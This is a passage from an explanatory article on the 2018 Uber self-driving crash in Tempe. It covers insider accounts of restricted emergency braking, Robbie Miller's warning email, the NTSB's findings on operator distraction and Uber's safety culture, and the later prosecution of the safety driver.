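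### Uber's later software

By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed how the software tracked objects and how it braked. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross in the middle of a block. Uber had first shortened the action suppression delay and then removed it. The car could now brake hard even when that would only lessen the impact of a collision, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash.

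At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software to estimate what difference the changes would have made. This version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

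The result is consistent with the log, since it shows that the original sensor data contained enough information to recognise Herzberg in time. It is weaker evidence of how safe the new software was, because Uber ran the test itself on a crash its engineers already knew about. The new version also included other changes, so the test cannot show which of them led to the better result.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. That may not mean the delay had been unnecessary from the start, because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it rarely has to brake hard enough to count as an emergency.

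## Causes, responsibility and later versions of the story

The log shows what Uber's software did on Mill Avenue, but not why the company had set it up that way. People inside Uber revealed some of the reasons in late 2018. A year later, the NTSB gave its own answer to the wider question of what had caused the crash.

### The push for a smooth ride

In November 2018, Business Insider published an account by Julie Bort, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit. According to these sources, the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. They planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

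In November 2017, Eric Hanson of the product team sent a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". The document allowed one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Within a few weeks they had restored some of its ability to swerve, but not the hard braking.

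In the second email, the engineers gave safety as their reason. They wrote that emergency manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the operator was slow to take over and other drivers were not attentive, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions". The wording suggests that this was the origin of action suppression, the one-second delay described in the NTSB's reports, or of an early version of it. The evidence that the first email prompted the second is mostly the timing, and one employee's remark that gentler responses might also make for a smoother ride.

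Bort wrote that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". In a follow-up, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort dropped the "may have been" and wrote that wanting to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive.

The insiders also contradicted Efrati's sources about the perception software. Efrati had reported in May that it was "likely working properly", but a developer told Business Insider that "we all knew Perception was broken". Others said that the software mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, which made the car stop. Uber denied this and said the car stopped only for real branches. The log fits the developer's account better, since the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg and never settled on the right label.

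In 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton called Uber's decision to tune the car for smoothness a big mistake, but he disliked saying that the company had "disabled" emergency braking. In his view, if a car brakes hard at every bridge because its radar cannot tell a bridge from a stopped vehicle, a developer who leaves that feature out has not really disabled it, because it was never usable. A commenter replied, "You have something. You turn it off. You've disabled it." "Restricted" would have been more accurate, since Uber's software could still brake hard in some emergencies.

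### Robbie Miller's warning

On 10 December 2018, The Information published another article by Efrati, this one based on an 890-word email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, had sent on 13 March, five days before the crash. Miller sent it to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, to the head of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He also warned that some operators lacked proper training and that others kept their jobs after repeated mistakes.

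According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote in an email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He left Uber the same month he sent it. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car.

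Miller's figure of damage every other day would mean about a dozen incidents in February alone. That is hard to reconcile with the records Uber gave the NTSB, which list 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months of autonomous driving. He may have been counting scrapes that happened while a person was driving, or incidents too minor for Uber's list.

*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes Uber's reply, which promised "key safety improvements" before any return to the road. The reply did not address anything Miller had written, and Uber had given Business Insider the same statement the month before.

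Miller does not mention braking thresholds or plastic bags in the widely quoted parts of his email, so those parts neither support nor undermine Efrati's earlier account of the tuning. But his complaints about the operators matched much of what the NTSB later concluded.

### The probable cause

On 19 November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

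The main evidence came from a camera facing the safety driver. The car had been on public roads for nearly 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34% of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue as the crash. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The streaming company's records showed that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash.

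Vasquez told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and that, just before the crash, she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. But the tablet had recorded no input from her for the previous 19 minutes, and the camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before the drive. The phone was then out of view, so no footage shows her watching its screen, but the direction of her gaze and the streaming records together are strong evidence that she was.

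The investigators also considered what an attentive driver could have done. The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet from Herzberg and she had just entered the lane to its left. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond, allowing for the chance of seeing her earlier, on the curve.

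Two seconds is a short time to react, and an operator, unlike an ordinary driver, must also decide whether the car is about to respond on its own. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The agency was right to say only that Vasquez would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What contributed

The NTSB listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: the company assessed safety risks poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and did too little to address automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

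Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. In autumn 2017, the unit cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to log events as well as watch the road, and Vasquez had no colleague in the car who could have told her to put her phone away. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars.

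Uber already knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators doing so on video, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers checked the video infrequently, usually only after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

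Arizona contributed mostly through inaction. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, so Uber never applied. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test there on the same terms.

The last factor was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that "strongly indicates impairment". But the agency could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would slow down, and it found only that drug use was "possibly" the reason she crossed when she did.

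### Why the software is not on the list

The NTSB report describes at length how the software failed to recognise Herzberg or predict her path, although neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors mention the software by name.

Suppose a learner driver doesn't notice a cyclist and hits him while the instructor, who has a second brake pedal, is reading a text message. The crash wouldn't have happened without the learner's mistake, but everyone expects learners to make mistakes, which is why the instructor has a pedal. An investigator who wants to prevent the next crash will therefore focus mostly on the instructor and on the driving school that never checked on its instructors.

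The NTSB reasoned similarly. It regarded errors as normal in an experimental system and held that the danger to the public depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had already changed the software, and the NTSB's only recommendation to the company was to finish setting up a safety management system. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that automation had "played a significant part" but that the humans who could have prevented the crash did not.

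### The brakes that were switched off

Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have been another safeguard, but it was switched off. Uber and Volvo said this was because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

For the investigation, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20, the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

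That is only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference is that Volvo's system would have braked at once.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 or 44 mph, at the limit of the speed range Volvo had designed the pedestrian feature for. But the NTSB also had outside evidence from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. So the system would probably have helped a great deal, though 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of Herzberg's chance of escaping unhurt.

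Uber later moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Who answered for it

Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter long before the criminal case ended. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had a potential conflict of interest. In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She first pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

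The only person convicted was therefore the one with the least say over how Uber ran its tests. Some Uber staff were uneasy about how readily colleagues had blamed her, and one told Business Insider that "people were blaming everything on her." According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi conceded at a staff meeting soon afterwards that the company was partly at fault.

The NTSB's own reasoning can support a stronger version of this complaint. If a developer must expect its software to fail, it must also expect its operators to fail, because people are bad at watching machines that rarely go wrong. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, told the Senate much the same about drivers the day after the board's decision (Sumwalt 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). The agency called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". On that view, her lapse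 was as predictable as the software's, and Uber, which chose to rely on a single unsupervised operator, should come first on the list.

But complacency does not excuse everything she did. It explains why an operator's attention might drift after 73 uneventful trips round the same loop, but it is a weaker explanation for a show that began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber's rules made using a phone at the wheel grounds for dismissal. Templeton, who blamed Uber for putting "a negligent person in that chair, on her own", still thought that the insiders who blamed her were partly right. Uber's failings need not reduce her responsibility.

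### The car that couldn't spot jaywalkers

A second simplified version of the story came from the NTSB's documents. On 5 November 2019, two weeks before its decision, the agency released more than 400 pages of evidence, including the statement that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The next day, Fortune carried a Bloomberg story by Beene and Levin (2019), *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, whose full headline adds that the car "Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers". Readers could easily take this to mean that the car was programmed to ignore them.

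The claim that the software could not see people away from a crosswalk has a better source than the "false positive" one, and it is partly true. The software did not expect people to cross there, but the final NTSB report states that it "could detect and identify pedestrians". It could also predict a mid-block crossing if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. A jaywalker without a bicycle might have fared better if the software had recognised a pedestrian early and kept that classification. The headline leaves out the changing classifications and the discarded tracking history, although Beene and Levin mention the repeated reclassification later in the article.
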